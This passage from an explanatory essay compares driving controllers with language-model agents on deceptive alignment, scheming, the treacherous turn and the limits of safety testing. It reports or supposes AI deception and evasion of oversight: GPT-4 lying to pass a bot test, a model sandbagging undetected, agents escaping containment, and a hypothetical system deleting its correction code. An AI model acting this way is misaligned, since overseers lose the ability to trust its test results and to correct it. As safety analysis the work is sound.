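These programs show that narrow systems can deceive. They bluffed because winning their games depended partly on what opponents believed. Misleading others is useful much less often in driving, though it may sometimes help. For example, a controller might edge into junctions because oncoming drivers slow down, which is a bluff if it would have stopped for any driver who held their speed. This could be dangerous, but engineers could find it by watching the car at junctions, because bluffing other drivers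 wouldn't lead the car to behave differently when engineers are watching.

### The conditions for deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is harder to find because the false belief concerns the system itself, and the people who hold it are those who check the system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out what it would require. They start from a trained network that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective. The developers choose what training rewards, but they don't directly choose the network's objective, and the two may differ. For the network to become deceptively aligned, three further conditions have to hold:

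1. Its objective extends beyond the current training step, so that it matters to the network's plans what later versions of the network do.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for something, and has some idea of what that is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because the network can do something to escape it.

A small example from the same paper shows why each one is necessary. A robot moves on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of its five runs as possible. Training can change the robot after each of the first two runs, but not after that. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can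 go to B in the remaining three. A robot that can work this out will therefore go to A until training is over.

The robot has a reason to wait only if all the conditions hold. If its objective covers only the current run, it goes to B immediately, and training corrects it. If it can't represent the connection between its actions and the correction, it also goes to B, because it has no reason to give up a visit. If it expects training to last forever, it gains nothing by waiting, because it expects no safe time to go to B.

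Hubinger and colleagues discuss how a network might come to meet these conditions. Training might encourage a longer-term objective if the consequences of one run carry over into the next. A network might learn from its input data what training rewards. For example, a program that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might receive data about current AI methods, which could also help it infer its own situation. Training could also supply this knowledge directly, since small pieces of information about what earns reward help a network score well. They think this might happen even in a network with quite modest abilities. The third condition depends only on the network's expectation, so a network that was wrong about its chances of escape could still behave deceptively.

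Good performance followed by bad behaviour is not enough to show that a system is deceptive. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a system that earns reward by collecting gold coins and learns to collect anything gold. If it later finds gold cupcakes easier to get, it will collect those instead. This is goal misgeneralization, because the system did not collect coins in training to protect a plan to collect cupcakes later. Waymo's school-bus fault is not enough to show deception either.

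Carlsmith also separates systems that want reward now from those that want power later, using "want" loosely to describe what a system's behaviour aims at. A system that understands its training and aims only at immediate reward may well pretend to be better behaved than it is. But developers could expose it by giving it a task on which bad behaviour earns more reward. A system that is waiting for a chance to gain power has a reason to behave well even on that task, and Carlsmith calls this scheming.

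He estimates a roughly 25% chance that training would produce a schemer, assuming a model somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has trained by ordinary methods on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks. Scheming is plausible because many different goals would give such a model a reason to score well in training. But the reasoning that scheming requires may reduce the model's performance somewhat, and further training may change its goals even if it behaves well. The figure is his judgment, not a measured frequency, and it doesn't apply to a driving controller, which doesn't meet his assumptions.

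### Why varied tasks favour learned planning

Hubinger and colleagues' account begins with a network that plans, and they argue that training is more likely to produce one when the tasks are varied. A network can act on habits learned in training, or it can plan an action when a situation arises. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that simple rules are enough for perfect play. If most situations are new, training can't supply a good habit for each one, and a network that plans has an advantage.

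They express this with a simple model. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, and let N be the number of situations, each of which calls for a completely different way of acting. Let x be the amount of planning the network does when it meets a situation, and f(x) the training effort it takes to produce a network that can plan that much. The remaining effort, P − f(x), goes into habits, and training has to spread it over all N situations. The total effort that benefits any one situation is

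(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training will arrive at the value of x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 units and the network can use 200 of them to learn to do 10 units of planning. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 1,000 / 10 = 100 units for each, while the planning network has 800 / 10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, habits alone provide 10 units for each, while the planning network has 8 + 10 = 18. The two are equal at 20 situations, and the planning network has more units for each situation when there are more than 20.

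Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that several of its assumptions are questionable. One that matters for driving is that every situation needs a separate habit. A controller that can follow one bend can follow most bends, so a million bends may count as only a few situations. Rare events fit this assumption better, since closed lanes, floods and traffic breaks have much less in common than bends do.

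Other features of a task also affect whether a network learns to plan. A general method of solving mazes takes less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze, so pressure towards compact networks also favours planning. Pressure to act fast discourages it, and a driving controller has to make a new decision many times a second. Tasks that involve predicting people may encourage planning, because people plan, and a network that can represent their planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. This is more of a concern for driving than for Go, because a controller has to predict what a cyclist will do, although predicting a few seconds of her movement probably requires much less than a model of her reasoning.

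Programmers can write a system's planning procedure instead of having the system learn it. In the best Go and chess programs, programmers wrote the search through possible moves, and learned networks only guide it. The programmers also specify the search's goal, which leaves less room for an objective they did not choose.

### Three systems compared

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith asked which systems would have both a reason and the ability to seek power over people, and he named three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects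 of gaining power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person how people would react if it resisted being switched off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

His list and the three conditions only partly overlap. A system could be strategically aware but have no objective beyond its current task. The table combines them. "Design" means anyone can confirm the entry from how programmers built the system, "argued" means the entry depends on reasoning about what the system probably learned, and "measured" means test results support it.

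| Requirement | Driving controller | Go program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans towards an objective | Yes where engineers wrote a planner (design); unclear in a single network (argued) | Yes (design) | Apparently, on long tasks (argued) |
| Objective reaches beyond the current training step | Probably not (argued) | No (design) | Unknown |
| Models the fact that training is selecting it | Probably not (argued) | Almost certainly not (argued) | Partly (measured) |
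| Expects that pressure to end | Probably not (argued) | Almost certainly not (argued) | Possible (argued) |
| Advanced capability | No (argued) | No (argued) | In some fields, on some tests (measured) |
| Strategic awareness | No (argued) | No (argued) | Partly; unclear whether its plans use it (argued) |

The Go program is the easiest to judge because its search has one objective, to win the current game, and its inputs are positions on a board. It cannot learn from them that developers exist or that training will end. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner but says it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go, but that skill gives it very little power over anything else.

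A driving controller has richer inputs, but these describe roads, vehicles and people in motion. A planner that compares paths over the next few seconds does not score them by their effect on the next software release. Carlsmith judges that various self-driving cars plan but are not strategically aware, because they combine a route-finder that uses a limited model of the world with short-term traffic predictions, though he says he had not investigated this. Engineers can check much of this in a modular controller by looking at what the planner scores, but checking is harder in a single network. The assessment might be entirely different for a controller built on a language model.

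The third row is open to some doubt because training itself may teach a network what is being rewarded. A network trained in a simulator could also learn to recognise simulated graphics and drive differently when it sees them. That would resemble the digital organisms' response to their test, and it could cause crashes. But it would be deceptive alignment only if the network also had a longer-term objective and drove well in the simulator to protect it. Deceptive alignment requires all three conditions, so a developer needs to be right about only one "probably not" to rule it out. The entries are not independent, though, because a controller with a much broader model of the world might change several of them at once.

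A language-model agent works with text, and a lot of text describes how companies train, test and release language models. In tests, current models have sometimes recognised that someone was evaluating them. The measured entry for capability is based on exams like those on which AI models have beaten PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry. Passing these exams is not the same as outperforming the best scientists at research.

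Agents of this kind can produce deception within a task. Park and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, needed to get past a test that websites use to keep out bots. It claimed to be a person with a vision disability, which persuaded a hired worker to solve the test. Like a bluff in a game, this doesn't require any objective beyond the task. The two measured entries in the table don't show that a model has such an objective either. A model may be able to explain what would happen if it resisted being switched off, just as it can explain a bank robbery, without ever using that explanation in a plan.

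So the two developers' systems differ mainly in how many of the requirements are still in doubt. A driving controller seems to lack several, though the arguments for this are fairly good but largely untested. A language-model agent already partly meets some of them, and the most important unknown is whether it has a lasting objective of its own.

### Does deception require intent?

Some people would not call most of these cases deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarises a philosophical tradition that excludes accidental cases. On one such definition, a deceiver intentionally creates a belief that they know or believe is false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, asks for evidence that a system privately maintains an accurate representation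 of the truth while it misleads someone. It advises researchers who can't show both to be careful with words borrowed from human psychology. By this standard, the robot hand and the digital organisms did not deceive anyone, and it is doubtful whether CICERO did.

Park and colleagues reply that their definition requires only that a system systematically produces false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They think this is what matters for risk, because a pattern of false beliefs does damage whatever causes it. *AI Deception* (2025), a more recent survey, takes its definition from the study of animal signals, where researchers commonly speak of deception without assuming a plan. A harmless hoverfly, for example, benefits when a bird mistakes it for a wasp, even though the fly doesn't intend to deceive.

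Park and colleagues also argue that machines can have intent. Many philosophers hold that beliefs and goals are states that play a certain role in producing behaviour, whatever the states are made of. On this view, if the best explanation of CICERO's story about a girlfriend is that it was trying to win by gaining trust, then it had that goal. Others respond that language models only play roles. Park and colleagues answer that a model can learn to play a deceptive role, sometimes unexpectedly, and that its audience will still form false beliefs.

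However, the critics have a good practical point. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that beliefs can be a matter of function but finds them hard to attribute to language models, because what a model appears to believe changes easily with context. Models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a researcher who sets up a scene with a villain may get villainous answers that reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

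A looser definition of deception seems enough to decide whether people need protection from a system's outputs. Intent, or something that functions like it, matters more for predicting what the system will do after a fix. White lines on a screen stopped a robot that had learned one misleading movement, but they might only delay a system that could model its evaluators. Developers can sometimes test for such intent by changing whether the system would benefit from a person's false belief. If an agent reports that its program passed tests it never ran, for example, they could give it the same task with a reward that doesn't depend on the report. If the false reports persist, imitation or error becomes a more likely explanation.

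### Volkswagen and Cruise

In two well-known cases of deception involving cars, the intent to deceive came from people. The first, which a reader mentions in a comment under Muehlhauser's post, involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the full pollution controls during a test and relaxed them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

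The cars' outward behavior was much like that of Ofria's organisms, but the software had no objective of its own and did what engineers had written it to do. The people responsible met all the conditions for deceptive alignment. They wanted to keep selling cars long after the test, understood what the regulators were measuring, and knew that each test would end.

In the second case, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

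In both cases regulators needed evidence that the company had not selected for them. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and the Cruise car's cameras had recorded the dragging. A regulator worried about deception in the driving industry would probably learn more from such evidence than from searching a controller's network for hidden plans.

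## A formal line between safe and unsafe training

Engineers often can't tell what objective a network has learned, but they know how they trained it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argue that knowing the training method is often enough to rule out one worrying kind of failure. All three are from Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and Intel's *Mobileye Raises the Bar* (2020) lists Shashua as its president and chief executive. Mobileye had a commercial interest in showing that most machine learning is safe, but readers can check the paper's proof themselves.

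They distinguish two ways of learning. In learning from data, developers collect examples in advance and train a network to match them. In learning from experience, usually called reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more. They consider it risky to build a fairly good product from data, release it, and let it keep learning from experience among real people. This requires no new technology.

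### The empty cars

Suppose a company releases millions of self-driving cars that are safe enough but not yet expert, and lets them improve by reinforcement learning on the road. Its engineers write a reward with three parts:

R = c₁ × safety + c₂ × usefulness + c₃ × comfort

Safety is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. Usefulness is minus the car's average shortfall from the legal speed, in miles per hour. Comfort is minus the average jerk, which is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes. The weights c₁ to c₃ set how much each part counts. The highest possible score is zero, which a car gets if it never crashes, always drives at the legal speed and never jolts.

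A taxi with customers can't score zero, because it has to pull over, wait and set off again, but an empty car on a highway nearly can. In the paper's story, all the cars suddenly stop one day. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away along the highway at exactly the legal speed. The cars lose some reward by stopping, but they make up for it over many undisturbed miles. The engineers' reward didn't include the requirement that people be able to use the cars. They could add a term for passengers, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a powerful enough optimiser to find some other gap.

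This is a thought experiment, and anyone watching would see at once that something was wrong. The harm in the second example is harder to notice. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is rewarded for making people happy. It learns that people tend to be happier when they are less intelligent. Its conversations begin to make them less intelligent, and a generation might pass before anyone notices.

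### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Almost any technology can do harm that its inventors didn't foresee. Self-driving cars could work exactly as intended and still put professional drivers out of work, leading to social unrest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the usual account of AI alignment would count this outcome as an alignment failure, and that by the same standard the combustion engine would be unacceptable too.

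They call a misalignment strategic if the system changes the world during training to raise its reward, as the cars do when they get rid of their passengers. They call it agnostic if training only fits the system to the world as it is, and the harm comes afterwards. Their example is Netflix, whose recommendation system learned what viewers liked, with binge viewing emerging only after the system was launched. They call a learner that isn't strategic "safe", a much narrower sense of the word than usual.

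The formal version needs an alignment verifier, a function that takes a record of successive states of the world and returns 1 if the record is consistent with human interests and 0 if it isn't. Nobody knows how to write this function as a program, so it is an imaginary perfect judge. It also needs a buffered environment, a simulator in which the system has the same kinds of observations and actions as in reality but affects only a simulated world. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and the verifier would reject at most a small share, d, of the records that its finished policy (its rule for choosing actions) produces there.

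### What the first theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 states that learning from fixed data is non-strategic. The proof treats the data set as a simple simulator that draws a recorded example at random, receives the network's answer, and draws another example regardless of that answer. The verifier checks only the examples, so its verdict doesn't depend on what the network does, and examples that were acceptable at the start remain acceptable.

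The proof is correct, but the result follows largely from how the problem is set up. A network that outputs "accelerate" for every picture of a red light passes, just as a good one does, because the verifier doesn't check the network's outputs. Ignoring the actions would do no harm in a driving simulator, where the effect of accelerating appears in the next state, with the car in the middle of the junction, but a fixed data set has no next state.

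The definition also excludes harm outside the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a non-strategic learner can produce a policy that does damage in the real world, but they classify this as a butterfly effect or malicious use. The network that relied on the dashboard light would still count as non-strategic. The definition thus excludes most of the distribution shift that causes problems for driving controllers. It also excludes some deception, since Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a language model like CICERO's learning to lie from human games.

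The paper addresses one risk, that the search for reward will itself find a way to rearrange the world, and identifies a kind of training in which this can't happen. It doesn't claim that a network trained on fixed data will drive well. A developer who trains a controller only on recordings could still reasonably worry less about a policy like that of the empty cars and spend the time on rare events.

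### How many samples are enough

Theorem 2 deals with reinforcement learning in a simulator. It depends on what the paper calls the human validator assumption, that a person who watches a record from the simulator can tell whether it is aligned. The developers fix a policy, draw records of its behaviour at random, and have a person check them. If the person approves every one of at least

log(1/v) / d

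records, the developers can conclude with confidence 1 − v that at most a share d of the policy's behaviour in the simulator is misaligned. The logarithm is the natural one.

The reasoning is short. If more than a share d of the records were misaligned, the chance that a random one is fine would be less than 1 − d, and the chance that m of them are all fine would be less than (1 − d)^m. This is never more than e^(−dm), which falls to v when m reaches log(1/v) / d. (The printed proof garbles the inequality, but the result is right.)

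For 95% confidence, v is 0.05 and log(1/v) is about 3. A person then has to approve 300 trips to show that at most one in a hundred is misaligned, and about 3 million to show that at most one in a million is. If each trip takes a minute to watch, those 3 million trips take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Even then, a fleet that makes a million trips a week could have a misaligned one every week.

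The same arithmetic gives a figure that the research institute RAND published in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. American roads have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so d is 0.0000000109 per mile, and 3 divided by d is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there were one death along the way, the figure would rise to about 435 million miles under their formula for imperfect cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

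Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows that a fleet can now approach RAND's figure of 275 million miles for deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, 200 million miles would give only about 89% confidence that they match human drivers. The theorem also applies only to a fixed policy, so a single version of the software would have to drive all 275 million miles, which would take more than two and a half years at the fleet's 2025 pace of two million miles a week.

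Simulated miles cost far less, but the conclusion applies only to the simulator. If a share g of trips would turn out differently on the road, the real share of misaligned trips could be as high as d + g. The driving company Waabi claims a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator by its own testing method, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score isn't a share of trips, but if it were, the remaining 0.3% would be 3,000 trips in a million, which would make a limit of one in a million almost meaningless. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, thinks companies should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

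An imperfect validator weakens the result too. If the person notices only half of the misaligned trips, 3 million approvals show that at most two in a million are misaligned, which is still useful. But no number of approvals will rule out a kind of misalignment that the person never notices. The evaluators of the grasping robot had this problem, even though the task was narrow and the robot was simulated. The test would also fail if a system could recognise the simulator and behave differently there.

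### Predictions that change the data

Theorem 1 requires examples that don't respond to the network, and a data set on a disk meets this requirement. But companies retrain their networks on new data, which the previous version may have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant may default and therefore charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

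Suppose, in a case based on another of their examples, that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast 50%, and that each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the default rate by one point. The bank forecasts 70%, and 72% default. It retrains and forecasts 72%, and 72.2% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the outcome agree at about 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because retraining no longer changes it.

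If the bank tries many forecasts on real borrowers and keeps the one with the smallest average squared error, it will choose 75%. That forecast is too high, since only 72.5% of the borrowers will then default. But its error is slightly smaller than the accurate forecast's, 0.2000 against 0.2006, because outcomes are easier to predict the further their probability is from 50%. Choosing forecasts this way therefore rewards the bank's system for causing defaults.

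This supports the paper's distinction better than its own proof does. Retraining the first system increased defaults, but the system was agnostic because it treated last year's borrowers as fixed at each round and so never selected a forecast for its effect on them. The second system was strategic because it learned from the effects of its own forecasts and began to exploit them. More borrowers default under either system, so they have little reason to prefer the first. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible even when predictions influence events, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

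Training details that seem harmless can affect whether a system exploits its influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained in summer faces an ordinary distributional shift when it is used in snow. If its warnings prevent crashes, it has caused a shift itself, in this case a welcome one.

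In a simple test, a network repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the network predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Networks trained by the ordinary method, which adjusts them a little after each error, almost never learned to make a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

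Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many networks side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups trained this way often learned to make the bad prediction. The scoring rule hadn't changed, but networks that happened to predict too high ended up in an easier environment, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them.

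In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions of what readers would click more accurate and produced larger changes in who the readers were and what interested them. Only networks more than 60% accurate showed the extra change, so a weak system might pass a check that a better version would fail. Moving the networks between separate copies of the environment mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service. One standard reinforcement-learning method sometimes failed a similar test without any outer loop, even though the researchers had set it to value only immediate reward.

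A company that releases several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best results has built an outer loop, even if it doesn't call this training. Suppose a robotaxi firm compares versions by how rarely they need remote help. A version that frightens riders away from difficult trips would score better than one that riders trust with those trips. Even if every network had learned from fixed recordings, as Theorem 1 requires, the firm would still have selected a version for changing its passengers' behavior. Engineers could catch this fairly easily by also comparing the trips each version drove.

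### Training in 2025 and 2026

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in a simulator can be safe if the human validator assumption holds, and that reinforcement learning in the real world is not safe without further research. Driving companies have mostly trained in simulators. Mobileye (2018) had already trained offline the part of its software that proposes actions, and used a separate system to approve or reject them. In January 2026 Shashua told investors that the company trains its planning by reinforcement learning among many simulated road users and can reach "a billion training hours overnight" (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). He explained that planning needs far more data than vision because a car's actions influence other drivers.

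Simulation can even replace human examples. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by having it practise among copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The policy achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks.

Waymo combines the two kinds of learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop, in which the driving software learns by reinforcement in a simulator, and an outer loop that uses the fleet's records. A program called the Critic finds poor driving in these records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the software on them, tests it in the simulator, and releases it after a safety review. This process resembles the bank's yearly retraining more than it resembles reinforcement learning on the street or learning from fixed data. The cars don't adjust themselves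 to a reward as they drive, but each version of the software influences the records that train the next. An added danger is that Waymo may favour the wrong thing when it chooses which version to release.

The Critic also does much of the human validator's work, understandably, since the alternative is having people watch millions of trips. But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual arrangement of cones, the simulator may never produce it and the Critic may never flag a car that handles it badly. Waymo warns that without a good critic the software risks "grading its own homework". Each car also runs a separate program that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This should prevent many collisions, but it would probably let the empty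 cars continue, because they break no law and hit nothing.

Language-model agents fit the paper's conditions less well. Developers usually start by training them on a huge collection of text, which Theorem 1 covers. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that people prefer or for completed tasks such as repairing a program. Much of this reinforcement learning takes place on isolated computers, but these are buffered environments only if nothing the agent does there can affect anything outside. In 2026, some agents got out of environments that were supposed to contain them. An agent that trains with a live internet connection is learning in the real world by the paper's standard.

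The human validator assumption is also much harder to satisfy for such an agent. A person can watch a simulated car for a minute and see whether it did something terrible, but may be unable to tell whether a thousand changes to a program are all harmless, or whether a pleasant conversation is one of millions that slowly make people less intelligent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "the matrix problem", after the film in which people don't know that their world is false, and they leave it unsolved. They think an application probably has to be narrowly defined before developers can show that a human validator exists for it. Even then it takes work, but the developer of a driving controller can add camera angles, compare the simulator with the road, and measure how often validators miss a planted mistake. A faithful simulator for an agent that deals with people would have to include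 those people and how the agent's conversations change them over many years.

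## Why good test results say less about a general system

If a company reviews 300 simulated trips by a driving controller and approves them all, it can draw a conclusion about other trips only if the controller drives the same way when nobody is checking. Engineers can usually assume this of a driving controller. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave better during it than at other times, and people disagree about how much a developer could then learn from the results.

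### The safety test objection

In 2014, the legal scholar John Danaher set out the case for testing on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, while discussing Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity. He noted that developers of self-driving cars give their software a specific goal, to take a car safely to its destination, and test it rigorously before release. Critics of Bostrom could ask why developers of a superintelligence couldn't do the same. Danaher called this the safety test objection. It accepts that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but claims that rigorous tests in a closed environment would reveal the danger before release.

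Bostrom argues that a friendly system and an unfriendly one both have a reason to behave well until someone lets them out, so good behavior in tests does not show which kind a system is. He calls the unfriendly system's later change in behavior the treacherous turn. Danaher compares its earlier good behavior to that of an expert pool player who loses a few games on purpose so that his opponent will bet more on the next one.

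The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this answer with a point about sampling. Even if 300 apples drawn at random from one barrel are all sound, a second barrel could be full of bad ones. The first barrel is still some evidence about the second if the two are alike, and people often rely on such evidence. Physicists have only measured the electron's mass in the past, yet nobody expects a different result tomorrow. So a developer needs a particular reason to think that a system will behave differently in use than it did in tests.

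One possible reason is that a system gains options as it becomes more capable. Suppose programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad reasoning, suspends the system, and lets them edit its goals. The code works in every test. A later, more capable version predicts that it will achieve less of its current goal whenever the code runs, so it deletes the code. The tests were accurate, but they covered only earlier versions, which had not found this option.

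Yudkowsky illustrates the other reason, strategy, with the example of a possible con man. Someone promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would also let him steal ten billion from you if he were a con man. On Tuesday you test him by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills, and he hands over every one. Both an altruist and a con man would do that, so you learn almost nothing about which he is.

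### What fifty passes prove

Bayes' rule shows how much a series of passes should change a developer's mind. Let b be the probability, before any testing, that a system is bad. Let q be the chance that a bad system passes one test, and suppose that a safe system always passes. After n independent passes, the probability that the system is bad is

b × qⁿ / (b × qⁿ + 1 − b)

Suppose b, the share of systems that are bad, is 10%, and q, the chance that an ordinary faulty system passes a given test by luck, is 90%. Out of 10,000 systems, 1,000 would be bad, and only about five of those would pass 50 tests in a row. All 9,000 safe systems would pass too, so a system that passes all 50 has about a 0.06% chance of being bad.

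Now suppose the bad systems recognise tests and behave well in them. All 1,000 pass all 50 tests, and the probability stays at 10%, as it would even after 50,000 tests.

A system that recognises only some tests falls between one that recognises none and one that recognises all of them. If it recognises and passes 80% of tests, and fails the rest as often as the ordinary faulty system does, it passes each test 98% of the time. After 50 passes there is still a 3.9% chance that the system is bad, and a developer would need about 260 passes to reduce that chance to 0.06%.

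A developer won't know in advance which kind of bad system to expect. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 bad systems have ordinary faults and 100 recognise every test. About five of the 900 will pass 50 tests in a row, as will all of the 100. A system that passes all 50 has about a 1.2% chance of being bad, almost entirely because it could be one of the 100. More tests of the same sort would barely reduce that chance.

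A developer of a driving system might think that only one of the 1,000 bad systems would recognise tests, because a controller seems to lack most of what deceptive alignment requires. Fifty passes then reduce the risk to about 0.07%. So the same results can reassure one developer much more than the other, even though both started with a 10% chance of a bad system. These starting numbers are invented, and the difference between the developers is only as credible as the reasons for choosing them.

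The calculation also overstates the evidence from driving tests, because it treats the tests as independent. A controller that misreads closed lanes will pass any number of tests without closed lanes. But once engineers know about the problem, they can add closed lanes to the tests, and the controller won't hide its mistake.

### The cost of doubting every test

Danaher thought Bostrom's answer had a serious drawback, since it seemed to mean that no amount of testing could ever rule out a treacherous turn. He later developed this point in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Many people argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose, and that the world appears to contain a lot of it. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to conclude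 that suffering has no purpose just because they can't see one.

Critics say this reply also supports unacceptable conclusions. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a badly injured child in the woods. If any suffering may serve a greater good that humans can't grasp, he can't be sure that he ought to help. Danaher thinks doubts about AI could spread in a similar way. If a system can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car might already be superintelligent and waiting to be released onto the highways.

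Danaher sees two ways to respond. Someone who finds the suspicion about Google's car absurd could conclude that Bostrom's argument needs revising and that developers should keep trusting the careful testing that has served them well. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should worry even more than Bostrom does, and should perhaps want all AI research to stop. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but asks people on both sides to decide how probable a scenario has to be before they take it seriously.

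The Bayes example answers part of this. When a bad system would pass a test as easily as a safe one, a pass doesn't change the probability that the system is bad. Engineers knew enough about the design and abilities of Google's car to consider it extremely improbable, before any test, that the car was a hidden superintelligence. The treacherous turn gives no reason to revise that estimate. People can therefore distrust good results from a system that might be deceptive without distrusting every system that passes.

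Danaher also supposed that Bostrom, who reasons in probabilities, would heavily discount the danger if a lot of evidence suggested that a system was harmless. But even a lot of evidence can be weak if a dangerous system would have produced it too. Danaher's question about standards is still hard to answer for a general system beyond human ability, because there is no record of earlier ones to estimate the starting probability of danger from.

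### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, wishes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that AI safety research were like car safety research. Car companies run crash tests to find out what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then test the cars in light traffic, where a steering fault will probably show up. A problem that gets through tends to cause, at worst, a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a new design. Karnofsky admits that this is oversimplified, and Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how a fault can return after a recall. Even so, people could see the Waymo cars drive into closed lanes, and nobody had to wonder whether the cars were concealing anything.

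Holden Karnofsky's "AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure" describes four problems that could make a general system harder to test than a car. One is the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while many of his rivals were caught doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators established that he had been doping too. If developers find that a system sometimes falsifies its results, change its training, and then see fewer false results, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them. It may also have learned to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught. That would be an improvement if developers could audit it often enough.

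A system may behave well while people can shut it down or retrain it, and badly when they no longer can. This is called the King Lear problem, after the Shakespeare play in which Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he has no power over them. Karnofsky calls this loss of power arguably the most inconvenient distribution shift possible. Regulators could test Volkswagen's diesel cars on ordinary roads, but nobody should test a system by giving it a real chance to take control.

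Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" was that researchers could only study systems too weak to show the behaviour that worried them. When he wrote, it wasn't entirely clear that a system could learn to deceive its supervisors even if someone trained it to. He expected the problem to be temporary, and much of it has since gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, states that the model can deliberately underperform in tests, when instructed to, without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

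The first contact problem concerns systems far beyond human ability. They might coordinate so well that people couldn't use one AI to supervise another, or alter their own networks to mislead anyone who inspects them. Methods that had worked on humanlike systems could then fail without any visible sign. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should be very confident that this will or won't happen.

He ends with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child invents. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money. The last two groups may do at least as well in the trials as the honest applicants. The developer of a driving system has an easier task because engineers understand driving well enough to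 judge what the car did.

### Competence with the wrong goal

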